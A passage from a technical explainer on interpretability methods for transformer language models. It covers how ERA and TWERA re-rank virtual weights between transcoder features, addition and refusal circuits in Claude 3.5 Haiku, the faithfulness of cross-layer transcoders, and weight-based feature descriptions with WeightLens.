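The weighting has a drawback if the weak activations are meaningful. In one of their failed case studies on GPT-2, Dunefsky and colleagues guessed that a feature responds to phrases like "with a total estimated". The guess fitted a number of examples, especially strong ones, but many of the weakest, which TWERA would play down, looked quite different.

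### Ten tokens

An invented dataset of ten tokens shows what the two scores do. The target is active on the first two tokens, with activations of 4 and 2. Four sources in earlier layers have virtual weights into the target. Unlisted features supply the rest of its input.

| Feature | Virtual weight | Token 1 | Token 2 | Tokens 3–5 | Tokens 6–7 | Tokens 8–10 | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
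| Target | – | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Source A | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Source B | 0.2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| Source C | −2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Source D | 0.01 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

For source B, ERA adds its activations on the two tokens where the target is active, divides by ten tokens and multiplies by the virtual weight:

$$0.2 \times \frac{3 + 1}{10} = 0.08$$

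TWERA multiplies each of B's activations by the target's activation on the same token and divides by the sum of the target's activations (the two factors of 1/10 cancel):

$$0.2 \times \frac{4 \times 3 + 2 \times 1}{4 + 2} = 0.2 \times \frac{14}{6} \approx 0.47$$

Both scores for source A are zero, as intended, because A never changes the target's activation in this dataset. A has the largest positive virtual weight, four times that of B, so a list of raw weights would put it first among the sources that excite the target. But it is active only on tokens 6 and 7, where it adds 2.4 to the target's input. That isn't enough to turn the target on, given everything else in the sum.

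To isolate the effect of the target weighting, suppose B had been active on only one token, with an activation of 4. Its ERA would be 0.08 whether that was token 1 or token 2. Its TWERA would be 0.53 for token 1, where the target is strongly active, but only 0.27 for token 2.

### The game feature after re-ranking

When Ameisen and colleagues sorted the game feature's connections by TWERA, many more of the top connections were interpretable. The other "say a game name" feature and the ultimate frisbee feature remained on the list, while many of the unrelated features disappeared. The researchers concluded that the virtual weights had contained a useful signal that the interference had hidden.

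The example supports that conclusion only in part. It covers one feature, and the people who judged the lists by eye knew how each had been sorted. Coactivation data would also improve the list even if the virtual weights meant nothing. Features that are active on the same tokens tend to be about similar things, so sorting by $\mathbb{E}[a_t a_s]/\mathbb{E}[a_t]$ alone would probably also put features about games and sports near the top. Comparing that list with the one sorted by TWERA would show the value of the virtual weights.

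Olah and colleagues later did rank connections by coactivation frequency alone, and compared this ranking with ERA and TWERA in small artificial networks. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison and added a learned method that did better than all three.

The ultimate frisbee feature is better evidence for the virtual weights, since it was near the top before any correction. Ameisen and colleagues also report a success in the larger model Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the connections into features for harmful requests came from features for various specific kinds of harm. But for the most part, they found such prompt-independent connections rather difficult to understand.

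### Small weights with high scores

In the table, source D outranks B on both scores, although its virtual weight is 20 times smaller. Ameisen and colleagues saw the same pattern in real data, where many connections with extremely small virtual weights had high TWERA scores. They concluded that TWERA relies heavily on coactivation statistics and, besides removing the large accidental connections, substantially changes which others look important.

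Some of this change is harmless, because the size of a virtual weight depends partly on an arbitrary choice of units. If we divide D's encoder vector and threshold by 100 and multiply its decoder vectors by 100, the feature has the same effect on the model, but its activation becomes 0.5 and its virtual weight into the target becomes 1. The cross-layer transcoder's training objective has the same value for both versions, since its sparsity penalty depends on the activation multiplied by the length of the decoder vectors. ERA and TWERA are also unchanged, but a ranking by raw virtual weight would move D from below B to above it. A tiny virtual weight with a high score is therefore not a mistake in itself.

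D's main problem is that it is always active. It adds 0.5 to the target's input on every token, including the eight where the target is off, which amounts to slightly lowering the target's threshold. This can't help explain why the target is active on tokens 1 and 2 in particular. Neither score reflects this problem, because both use only the tokens where the target is active. If D were active only on tokens 1 and 2, it would predict the target very well, but its scores would be exactly the same.

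Frequent sources also have an advantage because coactivation varies much more than virtual weights do. If one source is active every time the target is, and another only once in 10,000 times, the second needs a virtual weight 10,000 times as large to get the same ERA at equal activations. Virtual weights between vectors of similar length differ far less than that at the top of a list. Among 10 million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the largest overlap is only five to six times the typical one. Coactivation will therefore often determine the order, and the virtual weight will mainly adjust it.

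### The better a feature silences its target, the lower it scores

Source C has by far the strongest weight in the table. Suppose the rest of the target's input adds up to 5 on each of tokens 3 to 5, and the target's threshold is 1. C contributes −2 × 3 = −6, so the total is −1 and the target is off. Without C, the target would have an activation of 5 on all three tokens, higher than anywhere in the dataset. But C and the target never coactivate, so C gets the same score as A, which has no effect.

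A weaker inhibitor would get a larger ERA. If C's activation on those tokens were 1 instead of 3, it would lower the target's input from 5 to 3 and the target would stay on. C's ERA would then be −2 × 3/10 = −0.6, the largest in the table. If C is strong enough to turn the target off completely, its ERA is zero.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that any filter based on features occurring together will miss weights through which one feature consistently prevents another from activating. Attribution graphs have the same weakness because they normally include only active features. This matters for a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku in which "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for known people or for questions with known answers suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about an unfamiliar person, a researcher has to find out what turned the "can't answer"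 features off.

The researchers found this circuit by comparing pairs of prompts, one about a known person (Michael Jordan) and one about an unknown name ("Michael Batkin"), and studying the features that were active on at least one prompt of each pair. This requires some idea of which prompts to compare. They also suggested a method without this requirement, which is to remove active features one at a time and record which inactive features become active.

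*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* applies a similar idea to the weights themselves. Instead of multiplying the source's activation by the virtual weight and stopping there, the method calculates how much the target's activation would change without the connection:

$$\Delta a_t = a_t - \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(h_t - a_s V_{st}\big)$$

$h_t$ is the target's total input, and JumpReLU, the threshold function in these dictionaries, returns an input unchanged if it is above the feature's threshold and returns zero otherwise. For source C on tokens 3 to 5, the target's activation is 0 with the connection and 5 without it, so the change is −5. The average change over all ten tokens is −1.5, which moves C from the bottom of the table to the top. A still scores zero, because the target is off on tokens 6 and 7 with or without A's connection. B and D keep their ERAs of 0.08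 and 0.10. The new calculation can therefore distinguish an inhibitor from an unrelated feature, but it doesn't correct the high score of a source that is always on.

It also takes much more computation. The virtual weight is now inside the threshold function and can't move outside the average, so we can no longer collect one statistic per pair and multiply at the end. The calculation also has to include targets that are off. In the 10-million-feature dictionary, with 88 active sources on a single token and about 5 million features in layers after a typical source, there are around 440 million pairs to check. Fewer than 4,000 pairs coactivate. The calculation was feasible in the tiny model, whose transcoder has 4,096 features.

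Even this version would miss some inhibition. If a second feature identical to C were active on the same tokens, the target's input would be −7. Removing either connection alone would raise the input only to −1, still below the threshold, so both inhibitors would score zero. Removing active features one at a time would miss this inhibition for the same reason.

### A different dataset gives different scores

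The virtual weight between two features is the same for any text, but ERA and TWERA are averages over a particular set of tokens, so a single token can change the ranking in the table. If token 8 is replaced with one on which the target has an activation of 4 and source A an activation of 3, A's ERA rises from 0 to 0.24 and its TWERA from 0 to 0.96. A now ranks first on both scores, and B's TWERA has dropped to 0.28 although nothing about B has changed.

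A real dataset has millions of tokens, so one more token makes little difference to the score of a common connection. The score of a rare connection can still depend on whether the dataset includes the right kind of text. The 18-layer model had only been pretrained, and Ameisen and colleagues used pretraining text for its dictionary. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is also trained to hold conversations, they mixed in data from that later training. Scores from web pages alone could be misleadingly low for connections that Haiku uses mainly in conversations, such as those involved in refusing a request.

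*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) makes a related criticism. It notes that TWERA values often differ substantially from the raw weights, and argues that this makes the method sensitive to the choice of dataset. The sensitivity is real and follows directly from the formula. The difference alone is not a flaw, because a correction has to change the order of the weights to be useful. But researchers can't rely on a low score when they want to know what a model might do on inputs unlike the dataset. Source A already had its weight of 0.8, and the same potential effect on the target, before the new token arrived.

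One partial remedy is to report the virtual weight and the coactivation statistics separately, alongside their product. Ameisen and colleagues did something similar when they showed the raw weight next to each connection in the re-ranked list. Readers can then see that a connection with a large weight and no coactivation was never used in the dataset, and that one with a tiny weight and a high score ranks high because of frequent activity.

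High scores don't guarantee an effect on the model's output either. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* treats ERA and TWERA as stand-ins for effectiveness, a later score that estimates how much a weight changes the output probabilities. They are good stand-ins only if large effects inside the model usually affect its output.

### Connections through attention

Both scores start from the residual-direct part of the edge, so they leave out anything that an attention head carries from one token to another. This is a large omission for features that depend on context. For example, an ERA list for the citation feature in GPT-2 could include the semicolon features, which are active at the same position. But it would omit the direct contributions from the surname and the year at earlier positions, which make the semicolon part of a citation.

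A score of zero is therefore ambiguous in another way. Two features may never be active at the same position because they are unrelated, or because one is regularly active a few tokens before the other and an attention head connects them.

Fixed weights through each head's output-value matrix would fill only part of this gap, because they don't show where the head attends. Ameisen and colleagues point out that listing the weights one head at a time also leaves out paths through several heads in a row. They think a solution will probably require dictionaries for attention as well, with interpretable units that replace the heads as transcoder features replace an MLP.

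## Two-digit addition: one prompt's graph compared with the weights across all prompts

The other way to deal with interference is to study only the features that are active on a narrow kind of prompt. Ameisen and colleagues did this for two-digit addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They ran the model on all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 99. For each feature, they plotted its activity at the "=" sign for every pair of numbers on a 100-by-100 grid. Researchers normally have to describe a feature from a sample of the texts that activate it, but within this set of prompts the grid is a complete description.

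The grids also helped the researchers correct some mistakes. From text samples alone, they had thought one feature detected any sum ending in 5, but it actually detects a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

### The graph for 36+59

Haiku correctly completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. In the attribution graph, one path computes the last digit of the sum, while others estimate its size. In the feature names below, an underscore stands for any leading digits and a tilde means "about".

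The last-digit path begins with features for "_6" and "_9" on the two numbers. Attention heads carry this information to the "=" token, where most of the computation happens. There, an "add _9" feature feeds a "_6 + _9" lookup feature, which is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The lookup feature feeds a "sum = _5" feature.

Meanwhile, "add ~57" feeds the lookup feature "~36 + ~60", which feeds "sum ~92". An even rougher path includes features such as "~40 + ~50". The paths meet at "sum = _95", a feature for sums whose last two digits are 95. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the approximate sum and the last digit together determine the exact answer.

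The lookup features may seem unnecessary, since a feature for a particular sum could perhaps read the two numbers directly. But a single feature can't do this in one step. If attention patterns are fixed, its input is one term that depends on the first number, one that depends on the second, and a constant:

$$h(a,b) = u(a) + v(b) + c$$

It follows that

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

because both sides contain the same four terms and two constants. Suppose the feature is active on 1+4 and 2+3, and count its threshold as part of c. Both terms on the left are then positive, so at least one on the right must be positive too. The feature therefore also responds to 1+3 or 2+4, which don't add up to 5. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint, and it applies to the model's own neurons as well as to CLT features. A lookup feature avoids the problem by detecting one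 combination, and a sum feature can then collect the combinations that give the same result.

Ten ordered pairs of last digits give a sum ending in 5, from 0 and 5 to 9 and 6. A prompt contains only one of these pairs, so its graph can show only a small part of the inputs to "sum = _5".

### Suppressing one path at a time

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues set groups of features to negative multiples of their normal activation and measured the effects later in the model. Suppressing the last-digit features of either number also suppressed "_6 + _9", "sum = _5" and "sum = _95", but left the magnitude path mostly intact. Suppressing the rough magnitude features of either number weakened the magnitude path but did not affect the last-digit path.

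When the researchers suppressed "_6", the model confidently answered 98. The 9 in the tens place was still correct, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing "_9" should have given 92, because 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. They therefore advise against reading too much into the exact digits. Suppressing the "_6 + _9" lookup feature spread the model's prediction over a range of about five numbers, as expected if only the magnitude path was left to narrow down the answer.

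### The virtual weights between addition features

For the second description of the same skill, Ameisen and colleagues kept every feature that was active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts and examined the virtual weights between them. The connections from the 36+59 graph turned out to be examples of more general patterns:

| Feature | Connection on 36+59 | Further connections in the virtual weights |
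|---|---|---|
| "add _9" | feeds "_6 + _9" | feeds "_9 + _9" and "_0 + _9" |
| "_6 + _9" | feeds "sum = _5" | feeds "sum = _15" and "sum = _25" |
| "sum = _5" | receives input from "_6 + _9" | receives input from other lookup features, such as "_8 + _7" |
| "~36 + ~60" | receives input from "add ~57" | receives input from "add ~62" |

These further connections are missing from the graph for different reasons. The connection from "_8 + _7" to "sum = _5" is missing because its source is off when the numbers end in 6 and 9. The connection from "_6 + _9" to "sum = _15" is missing because its target is off. The source is on and raises the target's input, but the target stays off, presumably because the magnitude features indicate a sum near 92. On 56 + 59 = 115, other magnitude features could supply the rest of the input the target needs.

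Most of the connections made sense given the grids of the two features involved. Add features feed lookup features, which feed sum features. Some lookup features also raise the probability of matching answers directly. For example, "_6 + _9" promotes numbers ending in 5 without going through a sum feature. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last few layers. This agrees with earlier work by Nikankin and colleagues, who studied neurons and described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics", though the virtual weights also show how the heuristics connect.

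The researchers judged the connections by eye and did not report how many they could interpret. Unlike the attribution graph, the map leaves out the edges through which attention carries 36 and 59 to the "=" token.

### Why a smaller set of features has less interference

Ameisen and colleagues didn't multiply these weights by any measure of coactivation. Reducing the number of features was enough, because it leaves far fewer accidental large weights. Between random directions in 4,096 dimensions, about one overlap in 32,000 is positive and more than four times the typical size. A target with 10 million possible sources will have around 300 accidental weights this large, enough to fill the top of any list of its strongest sources. With 3,000 possible sources, only about one target in ten will have even one such weight.

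Training probably helps too, since it tends to separate features that are often active together, as many addition features are at the "=" sign.

This method also keeps inhibitory connections that ERA and TWERA would miss. A feature has to be active on ten prompts to be included, but the source and target don't have to be active on the same ones. A source that always turns its target off therefore stays on the map with its full negative weight.

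But the method can't remove accidental weights between two addition features that are never active on the same problem. It also removes real connections to features outside the chosen domain. And it requires a domain that a researcher can define and cover with prompts, which is easy for two-digit addition but impossible for requests for medical advice.

Ameisen and colleagues also published an interactive map of the virtual weights between 2,931 addition features in their 18-layer model. These features form at most 4.3 million pairs, compared with nearly 50 trillion for all the features in the model's largest dictionary. The 18-layer model answers 98.6 percent of the problems correctly, while Haiku answers all of them. Its addition features fall into families similar to Haiku's but are less precise. The general pattern is therefore not unique to Haiku, although the researchers used the same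 kind of dictionary for both models.

### The same lookup feature outside arithmetic

If the weights of "_6 + _9" describe a general mechanism, they should also matter in text that doesn't look like an addition problem. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*, reports that this feature is active in a wide range of texts. In one, a table of astronomical observations, earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the current one had started at minute 6, so the model predicted that it would end at minute 45.

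Another was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The journal was founded in 1960, so a volume's year is its number plus 1959, and the last two digits of the answer again come from 36 + 59. The attribution graph contained five features from the simple arithmetic graphs and others for journals' founding years. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "_6 + _9" feature with "_9 + _9", the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

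This result is better evidence that the connection holds across inputs than any result from the original prompt. The lookup feature had only a weak direct effect on the output, but its effect through the sum features was strong enough to change the year. The researchers had also predicted the new last digit from the feature's role in ordinary addition.

The same connection can still serve different purposes. On the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", which Haiku completes with 27, features for "4 + 5" push the model towards answering 9. But they also feed features that use 9 as an intermediate result, because other features indicate that a multiplication follows. The virtual weights show what "4 + 5" can contribute to both uses, but the rest of the prompt determines which contribution decides the answer.

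### Connections into "harmful request" features

The companion paper reports a second success with fixed weights, for refusals. An attribution graph shows how Haiku refuses a single request, such as one to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. To find what else can trigger a refusal, Lindsey and colleagues started from a general "harmful request" feature and followed its strongest connections, ranked by TWERA.

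They found that its inputs include features for specific kinds of harm, such as backdoors in the context of hacking. These features are mostly active in ordinary text, while the "harmful request" features respond to many kinds of inappropriate requests in conversations. When they followed the connections forward, they found refusal features in later layers.

As a check, they computed attribution graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts and ranked the features by their average influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused, and these were also strongly connected to one another in the prompt-independent weights. This agreement is encouraging, but the two rankings aren't independent. Both use the same dictionary, and features that respond to many harmful requests are often active together, which raises their TWERA scores.

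The researchers suggest that the model learns about separate kinds of harm during pretraining, and that later training connects them to general "harmful request" features. In support, they note that dictionaries trained only on pretraining text had very few refusal features. But that text contains few refusals, so such a dictionary might lack these features even if the model had them.

Most other prompt-independent connections were harder to understand, which Ameisen and colleagues attribute partly to interference and partly to the missing attention routes. Addition is unusually easy to study because the set of prompts is complete, each feature can be described exactly, and much of the computation happens at a single token. Ameisen and colleagues write that circuit research should ultimately produce interpretable connections that are valid everywhere, and that their own graphs are valid only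 locally. A 2025 review by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others similarly describes attribution graphs as "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 without directly showing how it adds two numbers in general.

### What the interventions tested

Suppose a graph has an edge from feature A to feature B, and a researcher suppresses A to see whether B becomes less active. Ameisen and colleagues point out that this test is nearly certain to succeed. In their method, constrained patching, they change A's activation, calculate the resulting MLP outputs once, and hold them fixed through a chosen range of layers. They also freeze the attention patterns. No other feature can respond to the change within that range, so B's input falls by roughly the amount predicted from A's decoders and B's encoder. The test is guaranteed to succeed if B reads from the residual stream at the end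 of the range.

An interference weight would pass the same test. Activating the Portuguese verb feature from the earlier example would raise the basketball feature's input as the virtual weight predicts, even though that connection has no effect on any real text.

The interventions do test knock-on effects. Suppose A excites B, B excites C, and C makes a token more likely. Suppressing A lowers B almost automatically, but whether C and the token's probability also fall depends on the original model's later layers. For 36+59, the drop in "_6 + _9" after suppressing "_6" is therefore weak evidence, while the answer changing to 98 is much stronger evidence. Lindsey and colleagues likewise consider effects on the model's output the most important form of validation.

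Even for outputs, the experiments are a fairly lenient test. The researchers usually suppressed whole groups of features and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. Switching features off often didn't change the answer, so they had to set the features to negative values. They suspect this was necessary because the features capture only part of the mechanism.

The 0.72 rank correlation between predicted influence and ablation effects doesn't separate nearly automatic effects from informative ones. Predicted influence includes both direct edges and longer chains, and Ameisen and colleagues held each ablation in place over a range of three layers.

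When the researchers perturbed the original model and the local replacement model in the same way, the two models' responses diverged over the layers. The direction of the replacement model's response became gradually less accurate, but its size could be badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalisation denominators cause much of the error in size. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar scores for direction, so the decline isn't specific to CLTs.

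None of these experiments tested the further connections in the table, such as the one from "add ~62" to "~36 + ~60". Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a small experiment that comes closer to testing prompt-independent weights. It compares two features that both seem to represent green and are active on the question "What is the color of grass?" Suppressing the first changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing the second had no effect. The downstream features with the highest TWERA scores were about naming colours for the first feature and about hexadecimal colour codes for the second. On a question about the hex code for green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from that code to the one for blue.

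The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when suppressed. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. Always ranking the right feature first would score 0, and random ranking would score 0.5 on average. Given examples of text that activated each feature, Claude scored 0.457. Adding the tokens that each feature directly promotes barely helped (0.446), but adding the TWERA-ranked list of later features instead lowered the score to 0.381. Given all three kinds of information, Claude scored 0.355.

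The prompt-independent connections therefore seem to carry some information about what a feature does in the original model. Ten groups is a small sample, though. The test also used TWERA scores, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the virtual weights and how much from coactivation.

### Does the dictionary take the same steps as the model?

A CLT learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs, but it may do so through different steps than the model uses. In that case, both edges and virtual weights misdescribe the model, even though they describe the CLT's dictionary correctly.

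A small experiment shows how this can happen. Researchers hand-set the weights of a two-layer network with four binary inputs so that it checks whether the first two inputs differ and the last two also differ. The first layer compares each pair, and a single neuron in the second layer combines the results. The researchers then trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without using any features in the second layer. Eight features in the first layer acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly to the second layer's output.

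The CLT's connections therefore run directly from the inputs to the answer. But removing the second-layer neuron from the real network eliminates the answer, so the network needs the intermediate step. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network did learn this step, because their first-layer features can't write to the second layer's output.

The training objective encourages such shortcuts. The sparsity penalty for a CLT feature depends on its activation times the length of its concatenated decoder vectors. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the concatenated vector has length $\sqrt{1+1+1+1} = 2$, not 4. An early feature that writes to several layers therefore often incurs a smaller penalty than a new feature in each layer would.

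Real language models show signs of the same problem. In a CLT trained on GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while jointly trained per-layer transcoders showed no such imbalance. In Gemma 2 2B, the two kinds of dictionary led to different explanations of how the model completes a well-known software licence. The CLT graph suggested that the model had only memorised the text. The per-layer graph also contained general features for lists of verbs, and these affected the model's output on an invented licence too. But nobody knows the true circuit in these models, so the per-layer version could be the wrong one.

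Other researchers questioned how much the small experiment proves. One argued that unfaithful steps matter only if they lead to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the network on values other than the 16 it was built for. One of the experimenters replied that two methods can agree on every input and still be different, as with multiplication by repeated addition and the method taught in schools. Another critic pointed out that a single layer could have solved the task, so a one-step explanation might be acceptable. The reply was that this network uses two steps, and the dictionary is meant to reveal them. A third researcher had trained CLTs for the Qwen 3 models with a penalty applied separately to each decoder vector. This made little difference to how active features were spread across layers, which casts some doubt on the penalty as the main cause.

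An unfaithful set of weights could predict Haiku's answers to ordinary sums well enough, but it would be less reliable for predicting the effects of editing the model or giving it an unusual input. The addition map contains intermediate steps, so the CLT hasn't reduced the whole calculation to one lookup. But the map also contains lookup tables, and in the small experiment the CLT produced lookup tables that the underlying model didn't have. Other methods also give a different account of addition.

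In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a generalised helix. They propose that the models add two numbers by manipulating their helices, using what they call the "Clock" algorithm. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* (2026) also reports circular representations in Llama 3.1 8B. To find the month six months after August, that model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts the result back to February.

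Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others explain in their review how a dictionary might hide such a structure. Training rewards a transcoder for preserving information but not geometry, so it can "shatter" a smooth curve into many separate features. Ameisen and colleagues see the accounts as largely complementary, since the precise and rough features they found resemble the separate calculations in the Clock algorithm. They also found features that don't fit the trigonometric account, such as one for numbers that start with 95. The interventions on outputs don't distinguish between the accounts. Replacing "_6 + _9" with "_9 + _9" changed 1995 to 1998, but moving a point around a circle of last digits from 5 to 8 could have the same effect.

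## Describing features automatically from their weights in GPT-2, Gemma and Llama

Researchers interpreted the addition features and GPT-2's citation feature by hand. That isn't practical for a whole dictionary, since the transcoders for even a small open model, Google's Gemma-2-2B, have more than 400,000 features in total. The usual way to automate the work is to show a second language model texts on which a feature is highly active and ask it for a description. In October 2025, Golimblevskaia and colleagues published two alternatives for transcoder features. WeightLens derives a description from a feature's weights, without a second language model. CircuitLens handles features that depend on context, using attributions on individual prompts. They tried WeightLens on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, so the results give some idea of how many features in ordinary open models can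 be understood from fixed weights.

### From weights to a list of tokens

WeightLens assumes that only outliers among a feature's weights are meaningful, and that these very strong connections tend to hold across contexts. It also assumes that if the weights connect a token to a feature, the token should activate that feature without any surrounding text.

The method works through the layers in order. For each feature, it first computes the de-embedding and keeps the tokens whose scores stand out. It then looks at the virtual weights from features in earlier layers and converts each one to a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the average:

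$$z_{st} = \frac{V_{st} - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

Here $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the weights into target t. Source features that score above a threshold between 3 and 4.5 count as outliers, and the tokens that already describe them become candidates for describing the target. WeightLens then runs the model on each candidate token alone and discards the token if the target feature doesn't activate. The remaining tokens, with some forms of the same word merged, make up the description. To list the tokens that the feature promotes, an optional step multiplies its decoder vector by the unembedding matrix, which turns the residual stream into logits.

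The number of accidental outliers depends heavily on the threshold. Gemma's transcoders have about 16,000 features per layer. If the weights from one layer to a target feature were meaningless and normally distributed, about 22 would still exceed a threshold of 3. A target in layer 20 would have around 440 accidental outliers from the 20 layers below it. With a threshold of 4.5, it would have about one. Real weights may not be normally distributed, so the true numbers could be higher.

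The forward pass, which tests the candidate tokens, therefore has to do much of the filtering. For a layer-21 feature that responds to plant-dwelling insects, especially larvae, the strongest connections included an unrelated feature for questions and FAQ pages. The test removed the tokens that came from such connections. Without it, a wrong token could pass from one feature's description to the next, and errors would build up with depth.

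Because of this step, WeightLens is not a purely weight-based method. Unlike TWERA, it needs no text corpus, but it does use the model's activations, with the vocabulary as a kind of minimal dataset. The test confirms that a token activates the target feature, but the effect could have come through any path in the model, so passing the test doesn't confirm the particular virtual weight that suggested the token. And because a token must activate the feature to pass, the description can't include anything that inhibits the feature.

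### The word "all" in two features

Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared the strongest fixed weights with an attribution graph for the prompt "The team completed all". They started from a feature in layer 20 of Gemma that activates on variants of "all". Its de-embedding was useless because the top tokens were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates the feature.

In the graph, however, the embedding of "all" made the largest contribution to this layer-20 feature (8.91). The two results are compatible because the graph compares "all" only with other contributors on this prompt, while the de-embedding ranks it against the entire vocabulary. A layer-18 feature contributed almost as much (8.03), and its weight to the layer-20 feature was also an extreme outlier among the fixed weights. The layer-18 feature has a sensible de-embedding, with "All", "all" and "ALL" near the top.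 WeightLens can therefore find the right token for the layer-20 feature by inheritance from the layer-18 feature, even though the direct projection fails.

Two other connections appeared in both analyses, one from a layer-16 feature to the layer-20 feature and one from a layer-0 feature to the layer-18 feature. In the graph, that layer-0 feature contributed 8.39 to the layer-18 feature, while the embedding of "all" contributed 60.67.

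Some of this agreement follows from the arithmetic, since an extremely large virtual weight will normally produce a large edge whenever both features are active. The graph adds evidence that the source features are active when the model reads "all", a check that an interference weight would typically fail. But the graph covers only one prompt, and the researchers say they can't guarantee that the connections appear in every context containing the word.

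WeightLens can give a correct but very incomplete description, as it does for a layer-3 feature that responds to Python code using matplotlib, a library for drawing plots. As expected, this feature has a strong connection from a layer-2 feature for words such as "plots" and "plotted". But neither word activates the layer-3 feature by itself, so WeightLens discards both tokens. It keeps "receptor", which does activate the feature by itself and often occurs in the texts where the feature is most active.

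The failed test has at least two possible explanations. The plotting feature may supply part of the input the target needs, with attention supplying the rest from earlier lines of code. Or the connection may be interference that happens to look meaningful. Golimblevskaia and colleagues conclude that one can't tell which from the weights alone, and has to look at what happens on real inputs.

### Coverage by model and by depth

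WeightLens produced a validated description for 58.8 percent of features in GPT-2, 32.7 percent in Gemma and 25.4 percent in Llama. Coverage was high in the early layers of all three models. In Gemma and Llama it fell sharply in the middle layers and partly recovered towards the end, while GPT-2 showed no such drop.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest that rotary position embeddings, which Gemma and Llama use and GPT-2 doesn't, may explain the difference because they introduce more nonlinearity. Rotary embeddings affect which positions attention heads attend to but don't affect the residual-direct path, so they could matter only by making features depend more on attention. The explanation is also hard to assess because the models differ in size, training data and available transcoders.

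The drop in the middle is probably not peculiar to WeightLens, though. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used weights to look for sparse autoencoder features with a coherent set of tokens. They projected each feature onto the vocabulary and required the top ten tokens to be similar in spelling and in embedding, and the scores to be concentrated on a few tokens. In two Gemma-2 models, 24 and 26 percent of features passed when the researchers projected the decoder vectors. The share was high in the first layers, lower in the middle and high again near the output. (The percentages depend on where they set the cutoffs, but the shape over depth changed little when they moved them.)

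In Llama-3.1-8B, many early features had coherent input tokens, but almost none did after the first third of the model. Almost no features had coherent output tokens at the start of the model, but more than half did in the last layer. A late Llama feature may therefore be easy to describe by the tokens it makes the model output but hard to describe by the token it is active on.

Context also accounts for more of the activity deeper in a model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (*ADAG*, 2026) measured this for MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They took 128 random neurons per layer, found the texts that activated each one most, and traced the activation back to the input tokens. The eight preceding tokens explained the activations well only in the first three layers. Transcoder features could behave differently from neurons, but a method that tests tokens one at a time will miss something in such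 a model.

### Are the descriptions any good?

To score the descriptions, Golimblevskaia and colleagues used a framework that several of them had helped to develop, which Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, describe in detail. It has four measures, all from 0 to 1:

- Clarity: a language model writes examples from the description, and the score measures how reliably these activate the feature more than random text does. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a stronger activation in about 75 percent of comparisons.
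- Responsiveness: a language model judges which natural texts contain the described concept, and the score measures how reliably those texts activate the feature more strongly than the others.
- Purity: the average precision on the same natural texts, which is low if the feature is also strongly active on texts without the concept.
- Faithfulness: the largest increase in how often the model's own output contains the concept when researchers scale the feature's activation up or down, as a share of the largest increase possible.

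The baselines were descriptions from the website Neuronpedia and from MaxAct*, a method by Puri and colleagues. In both cases, an explainer model writes the description after being shown the texts that activate the feature most strongly. WeightLens had an average clarity of 0.63 over ten layers of Gemma, against 0.50 for MaxAct* and 0.46 for Neuronpedia. Average responsiveness was similar for all three (0.77, 0.75 and 0.73). WeightLens had lower purity in all ten layers, with an average of 0.54 against 0.67 and 0.65.

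This pattern fits the matplotlib example. Knowing a token that activates the feature in isolation makes it easy to write new examples that activate it, so clarity is high. But the feature may also be active in contexts that testing single tokens doesn't uncover, which lowers purity. Adding the promoted tokens to the description lowered clarity in all ten layers, presumably because a token that a feature promotes may not activate it. Asking GPT-4o mini to turn the token lists into a sentence didn't help much either, so WeightLens can work without an explainer model, although the evaluation still relies on a language model as judge.

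These scores apply to features that depend little on context, which are easier to describe by any method. When WeightLens found no valid description, Neuronpedia's descriptions also tended to be poor, most clearly in layer 21. Weights therefore appear to be enough to describe a sizeable group of relatively easy features, about as well as reading many texts does.

Faithfulness averaged only 0.04 for all three methods. Golimblevskaia and colleagues think this is because a transcoder feature adds only a small part of the residual stream, while other features and layers carry similar information. They suggest changing whole circuits instead of one feature at a time.

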